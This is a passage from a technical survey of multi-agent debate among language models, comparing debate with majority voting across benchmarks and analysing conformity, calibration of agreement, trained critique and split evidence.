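Identical agents in an all-to-all debate always meet this condition. In a ring they may not, because each agent reads different neighbours and their beliefs come to differ. Choi and colleagues give an example of a ring of four agents in which only one starts with the right answer. After the first exchange, the agent opposite that one has a 20% belief in the right answer, and the other three have 40%. In the next exchange, the expected belief of the agent at 20% rises by 5 points and that of each of its two neighbours falls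 by 2.5, so the group average does not change.

Debate can change the vote even when the agents' average belief stays the same. As Yoa and colleagues note, it can change how correlated their answers are. In the three-agent example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, but a vote after one exchange is right 64.2% of the time because all three agents have shifted in the same direction.

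### Does accuracy really stay flat?

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents before any vote, and described the results as essentially flat. They call the first answers round 0 and report rounds 1 to 5, so their figures appear to start after the first exchange. The table compares the Qwen2.5-7B results with the accuracy of one agent working alone.

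| Test | One agent alone | After 1 exchange | After 5 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| MMLU, medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Four of the seven tests fit the martingale model well. On formal logic, accuracy fell by nine points during the debate. On arithmetic and GSM8K, most of the loss seems to have come in the first exchange, which the flat lines leave out. The model predicts no average change, so the agents did worse on these three tests than it predicts.

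A closer check gave better agreement. For sparse debates on formal logic, the researchers ran the next round five times from the same starting point and compared average accuracy before and after. Across two models and three rounds, average accuracy never changed by more than 2.3 points.

### What about the arguments?

In the model, agents update on their peers' answers but not on the reasoning behind them. In the treasure-chest problem, an agent would add one to the weight of 595 whether its peer had written out a correct derivation or only the number. But debate is supposed to help because agents can check each other's derivations. The theorem therefore shows that exchanging bare answers does not help on average, and leaves open whether exchanging arguments does.

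Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as a limiting case and add a term for evidence from checking. Suppose one of the three agents above answered correctly and two did not, so the weights are now 4 and 4. Checking the arguments then adds 1.5 to the right answer's weight and 0.5 to the wrong one's, which raises belief in the right answer from 50% to 55%. In general, checking helps if the right answer's share of the added weight (here 75%) exceeds the belief in it that counting alone would give. By the same rule, checking makes the agent less accurate if the wrong argument is more convincing.

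Their experiments showed both patterns. Qwen2.5-3B showed no drift toward the right answer, as the counting model predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a lead over the vote from round to round. They also held the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence that came with them. Correct evidence changed both the probabilities the model assigned to the answers and its final decisions, which is direct evidence that agents can respond to more than a count of the answers.

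The size of the benefit is less certain. Across eight tests with Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that lead comes from one test of 60 moral-judgement questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Over the other seven tests, debate led by an average of only 0.8 points.

Two other papers extend Choi and colleagues' model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has each agent privately critique what it has read, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to answers that agents hold with more confidence. Both prove that belief then drifts toward the right answer on average, provided that the critique favours right answers in the first model, or that confidence correlates with being right in the second. Whether real agents meet those conditions depends on their training and on the protocol.

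### Corrections and corruptions

Even if arguments do correct some agents, they can mislead others. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only while p is below a/(a + b).

Suppose each round of debate corrects a wrong agent with probability a = 0.20 and corrupts a right one with probability b = 0.05. The threshold is then 80%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy gain 10 points from corrections and lose 2.5 to corruptions, so they rise to 57.5% after one round. Agents that start at 90% gain 2 points and lose 4.5, so they fall to 87.5%. Later rounds move both groups closer to 80%. Debate can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones even when a right agent is much harder to sway than a wrong one, because a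 strong group has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose.

The same reasoning applies to the group's vote. Zhao and colleagues split debate's gain over the vote into contributions from three kinds of question, those where the right answer was outvoted, those where no agent had it, and those where the vote was already right. Suppose these make up 10%, 15% and 75% of a test, and debate corrects 40% of the first kind and 5% of the second but turns 5% of the third wrong. Accuracy then rises by 4 + 0.75 − 3.75 = 1 percentage point. For a stronger group with shares of 5%, 5% and 90%, the same rates lower accuracy by 2.25 points.

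These calculations assume that the rates don't depend on how many peers are right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who derived the threshold, also considers agents whose chance of switching is proportional to the share of peers that disagree with them. If right and wrong answers are equally persuasive to these agents, average accuracy stays flat, as in Choi and colleagues' model. If the chance of switching instead grows with the square of that share, majorities reinforce themselves. With the same a and b, groups above 20% accuracy would then improve and groups below it would get worse.

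Measured rates also need to be compared with those of agents that do not communicate. If a model is right on 60% of its attempts at a question and tries again, it corrects 60% of its wrong answers and abandons 40% of its right ones. These rates look like strong peer influence, even though the model has seen no other agent's answer. They imply a threshold of 60%, which is the same as the model's initial accuracy.

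For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna's recovery and vulnerability rates, which correspond to a and b, give a threshold of 73%. The agents scored well below that, so the formula predicts that discussion will help them. But agents that revised alone did slightly better than agents that debated, so a round of debate can be a poor use of computation even when it improves the answers.

Some corrections may fix the format of an answer rather than the reasoning behind it. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers on GSM8K with the method from Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. With the fixed answer format they used for their main results, the vote scored higher. Debate may have done better under the first method because another round gives an agent a second chance to write its answer in a form the scoring program can read.

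The threshold is one possible explanation for Kim and colleagues' finding that using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do about 45% of a task. The ratio a/b would have to be 0.82, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that value from the 45% figure, so it is not independent support for the explanation.

### When every agent has the same evidence

Tran and Kiela's inequality limits what agents can tell one another. If all of them see the same evidence X, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows, the debate transcript H tells an ideal reader who already knows X nothing more about the right answer Y:

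I(Y; H | X) = 0.

Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that when a model decides after reading a debate, the messages can improve an ideal decision only if they contain information that is not in the shared input.

The condition applies to the agents' combined evidence. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. An agent that knows only two of the numbers can do no better than guess, but one that knows all three can work out the answer. Agents with different evidence can therefore learn a lot from one another, but in the usual debate every agent gets the same prompt.

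Identical agents can still gain from one another's computation. A model may get 17 × 24 wrong until it is given another agent's working, 340 + 68 = 408, even though the question already determines the answer.

The argument also applies to voting, since extra answers from the same model contain no new evidence either. We therefore can't use it to determine whether discussion or voting gets more out of the same computation.

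### Right answers abandoned

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* examined how often agents give up right answers. Groups of three agents answered questions, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning. The groups used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B in all ten possible combinations. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows how accurate seven of the groups' votes were before and after discussion.

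| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
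| 3 Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Across all ten groups and three tests, discussion lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of 30 cases. Accuracy fell for every group on CommonsenseQA but for only four on GSM8K. Standard errors are about one to four points, so many of the small changes may be noise. The losses for two Llama agents with one Mistral are less likely to be noise, since they were seven to eight points on all three tests.

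The GPT groups hardly changed, while three Mistral agents fell to about the level of random guessing on MMLU. These results do not fit the idea that debate helps weak agents and harms strong ones. The threshold formula predicts that pattern only if all models have the same correction and corruption rates. A weak model may be worse at recognising good arguments and more easily misled by bad ones, which would lower its threshold.

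Most agents that began with a wrong answer stayed wrong, and more agents changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The fewer peers shared an agent's right answer, the more likely the agent was to abandon it. Some agents kept their answer in the first exchange but gave it up in the second.

The researchers read this as early evidence of conformity, in which an agent adopts its peers' answer because they hold it. But when an agent has a right answer that no peer shares, the question is often hard, so the agent may have been lucky and might have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway. The experiment had no group that revised without seeing other answers, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

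The researchers also told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers and should maximise it. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. If conformity is the cause, simply telling agents to value correctness does not remove it.

### What conformity does to the vote

Conformity can damage the vote without making the average agent less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows this with agents that, in each round, either keep their answer or copy a randomly chosen peer. They copy right and wrong answers equally readily, so average accuracy stays the same. But the answers become more alike until all the agents agree.

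Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, and in each exchange they copy a peer's answer half the time. Before any discussion, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. The five answers are equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones after one exchange, 2.2 after two, and 1.6 after four. Once all the agents agree, their vote is right only 60% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

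On harder questions, copying has the opposite effect. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right, the first vote is right 31.7% of the time, and copying raises that toward 40%. In both cases the vote's accuracy moves toward that of a single agent, so on a test where the model is usually right, copying will mostly lower accuracy.

Mixing different models does not prevent this. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. The models in a pair tended to make different mistakes, so combining their judgements perfectly would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. When the pairs sought consensus, they scored close to the average of the two models. The stronger model often gave up a correct judgement to agree with the weaker one.

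To beat a vote that uses the same compute, discussion has to improve individual answers enough to make up for the compute spent reading other agents' answers and for the answers becoming more alike. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimated the improvement needed for a debate with five agents and three rounds, which uses about as much compute as 22 independent answers. By this estimate, agents that start with a 60% chance of being right would have to reach about 70% to match a vote among those 22 answers, even if the agents' answers stayed independent. With a correlation of 0.25 between their answers they would need about 76%, and with 0.5 about 80%. These figures come from a rough approximation for questions with two possible answers, so they indicate how large the improvement must be but do not predict the score on any particular test.

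## Which changes make discussion worth having?

Designers of a debate can change much more than the links between models and the length of the discussion. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions behind any debate, and found that researchers mostly settle them by convention without comparing the options. Many variants beat ordinary debate, but beating a fair vote is a harder test. A fair vote must use the same models, training and evidence as the debate, with at least as much computation. Few experiments meet all four conditions.

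### Opposed debaters and assigned characters

Role-based debate makes agents disagree on purpose. Liang, He and colleagues proposed it in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) to counter what they called Degeneration-of-Thought. Once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. In role-based debate, agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the exchange and gives the final solution. The method worked well only if the opposition was moderate and the debate could stop early.

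The role-based method did badly in a later study by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, an earlier version of *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran five debate methods on nine tests with four models, using about six model calls per question. In the 36 combinations of model and test, the role-based method never significantly beat a single chain of thought, tying in 8 and losing in 28. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH, it scored 51.9%, compared with 72.9% for a single chain of thought and 74.0% for a vote. It corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, perhaps because an agent told to object will do so even when there is no mistake.

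A milder approach gives each agent a persona. Du and colleagues saw a small gain on MMLU from using professor, doctor and mathematician personas, but Ferreira and colleagues found a loss with their 23 small models. They wrote 50 unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and picked the three that each model represented most differently. They measured variety by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between personas. For two personas with similarity s, this is 1 − s², which falls from 0.75 to 0.19 as similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Over four tests, debates between the chosen personas averaged 81.9%, below plain debate (84.4%) and the vote (84.8%).

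Teams of three nearly identical personas did even worse than teams of very different ones, scoring 7.3 points below plain debate on CommonsenseQA and about 4 points below on GSM8K and MMLU. The loss in small models therefore seems to come from playing any character at all, rather than from different characters failing to follow one another's arguments. More capable models lost less, and with the largest, Llama 4 Scout, persona debate scored 87% on MMLU while the vote scored 83%. That result comes from one model on 100 questions, so it is only weak evidence that strong models can play a part without losing accuracy.

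### Different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits both voting and discussion. Models from different developers may fail on different questions, so one can correct another. *ReConcile* (2023) had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 discuss each question and state their confidence, which weighted the final vote. The method beat self-consistency and earlier debate methods across seven tests, and the variety of models brought the largest gains. But self-consistency uses only one model, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of discussion from that of having three models.

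Zhang and colleagues mixed two models by picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent writes. With the LLM-Debate protocol, the mixture averaged 76.7% over nine tests, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama did.

They report a 5.8% improvement over chain of thought, but their baseline is the average score of the two models' single answers. In their results, GPT-4o-mini's single answers average 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debate. On the seven tests that allow a vote, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's answers averages 80.4% and the mixed debate averages 80.0%. Adding a second model improved the debate, but anyone who knew which model was better could have done as well using that model alone.

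*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found much the same with three agents drawn from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mixed debate only occasionally beat debate among copies of the best model. In one comparison, mixed debate and copies of the best model both scored 72.9, while copies of the worst model scored 63.6. Someone who does not know which model suits the task can therefore mix models to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one.

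The fairest test of debate between different models compares it with a vote among the same models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's three-round debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The 95% interval for the vote's advantage is 0.5 to 1.6 points, and a second sample of questions gave nearly the same result. Both methods generated nine answers, but debate also required the models to read each other's answers.

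Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member's solo score by ten points or more, but in those cases the vote gained more than the debate (16.4 points against 13.5). Debate did best against voting with larger and more varied teams. Five agents built from four models roughly tied with votes among fifteen answers, and one version of those teams beat the vote on MMLU by 2.8 points.

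Combining models that make different errors may barely improve the accuracy of their vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between their errors fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points.

### Consensus or a vote at the end

Most debates end with a vote, but agents could instead talk until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of voting with three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half of the agents, more than two-thirds, or all of them. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an expert persona, took turns to speak. Three of the six tests mainly required knowledge. The other three required reasoning and were SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that take several steps) and MuSR (long murder mysteries).

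| Test | Single chain of thought | Debate, then vote | Debate until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, consensus did 2.8 points better on the knowledge tests, and voting did 13.2 points better on the reasoning tests. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which reached no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes agents check one another's facts, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. Voting's advantage on reasoning comes entirely from SQuAD and MuSR, since the two rules tied on StrategyQA. Debates averaged 1.4 rounds under consensus and 3.4 under voting, so debate length changed along with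 the decision rule.

The agents had talked before each of these votes, and the baseline was a single answer, so the experiment did not test whether either rule beats a vote among independent answers.

On StrategyQA, accuracy also rose by a reported 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own draft before reading anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when agents then saw only the solutions from the previous turn. LLM-Debate already works in much this way, so these changes mostly fix a weakness of taking turns, where later speakers tend to polish the first speaker's answer. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers, but a prompt that told agents to be critical produced equally varied answers and raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

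### Varied first answers and stated confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests two changes that keep the models identical. The first draws ten answers and starts the debate from five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B.

This selection discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. A vote among all ten easily picks the right answer. The selection keeps all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the right answer's share drops from 70% to 40%, and the discussion has to make up for that loss. The paper's proof that varied starts help assumes the point in doubt, that debate never becomes less likely to succeed as the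 number of different answers grows. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

The second change has agents state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained them with a reward based on log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that is right with probability p then earns on average

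p log w + (1 − p) log(1 − w),

which is highest at w = p, so an agent does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The training also rewarded right answers given after reading the others' answers and confidence, so that agents would learn how much weight to give each peer.

The table shows average accuracy over six tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
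|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

With both changes, debate went from losing to the vote to beating it. But the vote used untrained models and involved no discussion, while the varied debates generated ten answers before discussion began. Part of the gain may come from the training. With varied first answers and training only to pick the right answer, debate scored 74.0% with Qwen and about 70% with Llama, so the confidence reward added one or two points. Testing whether discussion adds anything further would require comparing these debates with a vote among the trained models' answers, with the same amount of compute.

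Choi and colleagues more directly biased the agents' updates toward correction, which also improved debate. It is hard, however, to know which answers to protect. An experimenter with an answer key can stop agents from changing any right answer, but nobody has a key for real questions. The obvious substitute is to protect the majority's answer, but the more a debate does this, the closer its result comes to that of a majority vote.

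### Training agents to use criticism

In Choi and colleagues' martingale model, agents count their peers' answers and never judge them. *Learning from Self-Debate*, from January 2026, adds a term for an agent's private critique, its own assessment of what it has read. In each round, the agent adds weight to the possible answers from two sources, the count of its peers' answers and its critique. Let m be the total weight that the critique adds, of which β goes to the right answer, and let p be the agent's current belief in that answer. The advantage of the critique is

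δ = E[β] − mp,

which is positive if the critique favours the right answer more than the agent already does. Under the same conditions as the martingale result, the expected belief then rises by

δ / (A + C),

where A is the total weight the agent has built up so far and C is the weight it adds in each round. If δ is zero, belief stays flat on average, as before.

The gains shrink because the total weight, A, keeps growing. Suppose an agent starts with a total weight of 5 and a 60% belief in the right answer. Each round, the three answers it reads add a weight of 3, and its critique adds a weight of 2, with 1.6 of that on the right answer. Then δ = 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, and belief rises by 0.4/10, or 4 points. Even if δ stays at 0.4, the next round adds 0.4/15, or 2.7 points, and the one after that adds 2 points, so belief grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents'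 answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Together these effects would explain why debates often improve early and then decline.

To increase δ, the researchers trained models to solve maths problems in two stages, training both stages at the same time. In the first stage, the model writes several solutions to a problem. In the second, the program picks two of them, for example one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and the model reads both and answers again. At both stages, the model earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Unlike debaters trained to persuade a judge, these models gain nothing by being convincing.

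The table gives average accuracy over MATH and three sets of competition problems, for debates with five agents and one exchange. The ordinary training used the same kind of reward without the second stage. The larger vote used 32 answers from the newly trained model for each competition problem and 4 for each MATH problem.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote → debate | Self-debate training: vote → debate | Self-debate training: larger vote |
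|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% | 65.0% |

After self-debate training, debate scored up to 4.9 points higher than a vote among the same five answers, while after ordinary training it made little difference. This is good evidence that agents can learn to use criticism. But a vote among 32 independent answers scored higher still on average with all three models. That is a reasonable comparison because, by the cost formula, five agents that reread all five answers once use as many tokens as 10 + 25r independent answers, or nearly 35 when the solutions are long. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with debate than with the larger vote on one of the two AIME sets, which come from a US school competition and have only 30 problems each. Self-debate training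 raised the average score of debate by 2.2 to 8.0 points, and that of the larger vote by about one point less with each model.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, separate the two jobs. Three agents write first answers, and three critics read them and write new ones. In training, the program scores each critic against the accuracy of the first answers:

The critic's score starts at 1 if the critic is right and 0 otherwise, minus the share of first answers that were right. That difference is doubled, and a small bonus for brevity is added.

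Excluding the bonus, a critic that answers correctly scores 2 if all three first answers were wrong, but only 0.67 if two of them were right. A critic that answers wrongly when all three were right scores −2. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 39.9% to 41.9% over five maths tests. Those figures average the agents' individual scores, so they do not show how the group would compare with a vote.

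### When each agent holds part of the evidence

So far, every agent has had the same question, and none has had facts the others lacked. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, study agents that each hold part of the evidence. In their example, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50%. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help, but the agents can tell whether the connectors match once they share the types.

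On a longer version of this task, combining the agents' probability estimates led to the right decision in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the product details led to it in all 60. So although stated confidence helped agents that shared a question, it is a poor substitute for the facts when the evidence is split among agents.

Several rounds can also help if an agent does not know what its peers need. In another task, one agent held a table and the other knew which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, the pair answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first, and 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Asking first no longer helped when Chu and Shen compressed the table enough to send it whole.

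In those experiments, the agents had clear instructions to select and pass on facts. Ordinary debaters do much worse, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found with a hidden-profile test. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each agent also saw two of six other criteria, which favoured the right candidate.

| Method | Right answers |
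|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate in which agents read messages about other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers from partial evidence | 1.0% |

Debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 points while using only slightly more tokens. Such a clear win over a comparable vote is rare, but the debaters still scored below random guessing. The larger vote did worse than the smaller one because most agents made the same mistake.

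The debaters collectively had the evidence but rarely combined it. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria on only 6% of the questions. Further analysis of the logs found that 79% of first answers named the wrong candidate. Agents whose four peers agreed on that candidate abandoned it only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were about other questions. The peers' agreement thus kept agents on the wrong answer when their private evidence should have led them to reject it.

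The single agent with all the evidence used 777 tokens per question, while the debate used 23,604. Whenever the evidence fits in one prompt and there is no reason to split it up, giving it all to one agent takes fewer tokens and is far more accurate.

### Checks from outside the conversation

An outside check, such as a program that runs the agents' code, can stop bad revisions without relying on any agent's judgement. Let p again be the share of agents that are right, and a and b the chances that a round corrects a wrong agent or corrupts a right one. If the check lets through a share g of the good changes and a share h of the bad ones, the share of right agents changes by

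(1 − p)ag − pbh.

In the earlier example with a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, a group at 90% accuracy lost a net 2.5 points in a round. With a check that passes 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, the same group gains 1.8 points and loses 0.45, for a net gain of 1.35. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that as the share of bad changes stopped by the check approaches 100%, the accuracy above which discussion does harm also rises toward 100%.

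The experimental results are more mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, AgentVerse ran the programs its agents wrote and let the agents use the results. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 85.6% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 78.1% for a single chain of thought, but on MBPP, a similar test, it scored 58.9% compared with 62.3%. With Llama 3.1 70B, it fell slightly short of a single answer on HumanEval too.

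The single agent could not run its code, so even the gain on HumanEval may not come from discussion. An ordinary vote would not work as a comparison, because programs rarely match word for word. A fairer comparison would be to generate several programs independently, run them all through the same checks and submit one that passes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on 80 Python problems, splitting the evidence between agents and checking the code, and compared it with a version in which the agents read irrelevant messages. Accuracy was 8.7 points higher with real messages, but the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +18.8.

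### New information, different errors or a reliable check

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, discussion helps only if agents have information that the others lack, tend to make different errors, or have a check that separates right answers from wrong ones. The promising cases all meet at least one of these conditions. Trained confidence and trained critique are attempts to build such a check into the agents.

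Two of these conditions also improve voting without discussion. The voters can be different models, and a program can test their answers before counting them. Discussion therefore has to improve on such a vote by enough to justify the extra computation. The case for discussion is strongest when the evidence is split among the models, because models that only vote cannot combine facts that each of them holds alone. However, ordinary debaters also made the worst use of discussion in this case.

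## Is agreement among agents a sign that the answer is right?

An answer that all five agents in a debate agree on looks more trustworthy than one that wins three to two, and a user without an answer key may have little else to go on. But most experiments on multi-agent debate measure only how often the final answer is right. They do not show whether users can rely on agreement to decide which answers to trust, or whether a group of agents can find a mistake in someone else's work.

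Suppose two panels of five agents each answer 100 questions, and each panel gets 70 right. The first is unanimous on 50 questions and gets 48 of them right, but splits on the other 50. The second is unanimous on all 100. A user of the first panel can accept the unanimous answers and check the rest by hand, but a user of the second can't use agreement to tell which 30 answers are wrong. Neither panel has shown that it can find the faulty line in a student's solution.

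### Calibration before and after debate

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The share of agents behind the winning answer can serve as a panel's confidence. If the panel is well calibrated, answers backed by four out of five agents should be right about 80% of the time, and unanimous answers should always be right.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between a panel's vote share and its accuracy, calculated over groups of questions with similar vote shares and weighted by the number of questions in each group. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 60 questions and gets 42 of them right (70%), and splits three to two on another 40 and gets 22 of those right (55%). The gaps are 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30 and 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

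Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made this calculation for the debates described earlier, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B discussed 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds.

| | Five independent answers | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and wrong | 2.4% (6 questions) | 16.4% (41 questions) |
| Calibration error | 0.079 | 0.271 |

The 95% interval for the difference in calibration error is 0.133 to 0.229, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate changed the accuracy of the vote by less than one point but made the panel look much more confident. All five agents agreed on about 38% of the debate's wrong answers, compared with about 5% of the wrong answers in the first-round vote.

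A user mainly wants to know how often a unanimous answer is wrong. The debates were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions. They were right on 56.7%, whether unanimous or not, so at least 16.4/(16.4 + 56.7) = 22% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis of one small model. About 7% of the independent answers were unreadable, compared with 4% of those in the debates, which may have reduced early agreement somewhat. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that low confidence will flag wrong answers. A panel that reports 57% confidence on every question and is right 57% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

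In another version of the experiment, agents saw one another's stated confidence, and the final vote gave more weight to confident agents. This version was 51.6% accurate, five percentage points below ordinary debate.

### Why agreement counts for less after discussion

If K agents answer a two-option question independently, and each is right with probability p, a unanimous answer is right with probability

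p^K / (p^K + (1 − p)^K).

If five agents each independently have probability p = 0.6 of answering a two-choice question correctly, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.078/(0.078 + 0.010), or 88%. Such agreement is strong evidence because it is rare, occurring on only about 9% of questions.

If the same agents copy one another at random until they all agree, as in the copying model described earlier, they are unanimous on every question but right on only 60% of them. Their unanimous answer is no more likely to be right than a single agent's answer.

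Some real agents find their own mistakes after reading a peer's working, rather than just copying the peer's answer, and agreement reached that way deserves more trust. But the final count doesn't show how agreement was reached, because a 4–1 split becomes 5–0 whether the dissenting agent found a mistake or merely gave in.

Agreement before discussion is also limited evidence, because copies of a model share misconceptions. Suppose each agent has an 80% chance of being right on 70% of two-option questions, and only a 20% chance on the other 30%. When five such agents answer independently and all agree, they are right 70% of the time. Adding more agents would not help, because a hundred copies would be as likely to agree on a wrong answer to the misleading questions as on a right answer to the others. First-round agreement is still better evidence than agreement after debate, but it is weaker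 than the formula for independent agents suggests.

### Panels of model judges

Models that grade other models' work could debate their verdicts instead of just voting. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested this with panels, each made up of seven copies of one model. Each judge gave a verdict, read the discussion so far and answered again, for up to ten rounds. The debate stopped early if all seven agreed, and otherwise ended in a majority vote.

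In LLMBar and JudgeBench, the judges choose the better of two responses. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything extend the task to images and other media. The last two tests in the table, TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench, mostly measure whether the models can answer questions themselves. The figures are percentage accuracy, first for a vote among seven judges and then for debate.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
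|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 57.8 → 58.8 | 66.2 → 69.8 | 60.3 → 62.6 | 77.8 → 81.8 |
| JudgeBench | 54.6 → 56.7 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 66.1 → 68.1 |
| MLLM-Judge | 61.6 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 60.4 | – | 68.0 → 69.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 85.0 → 85.0 | 68.4 → 67.7 | – | 83.5 → 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.2 → 41.6 | 62.4 → 58.5 | 53.9 → 55.3 | 72.0 → 74.3 |
| BIG-Bench | 70.8 → 71.1 | 76.6 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 74.0 | 81.5 → 82.3 |

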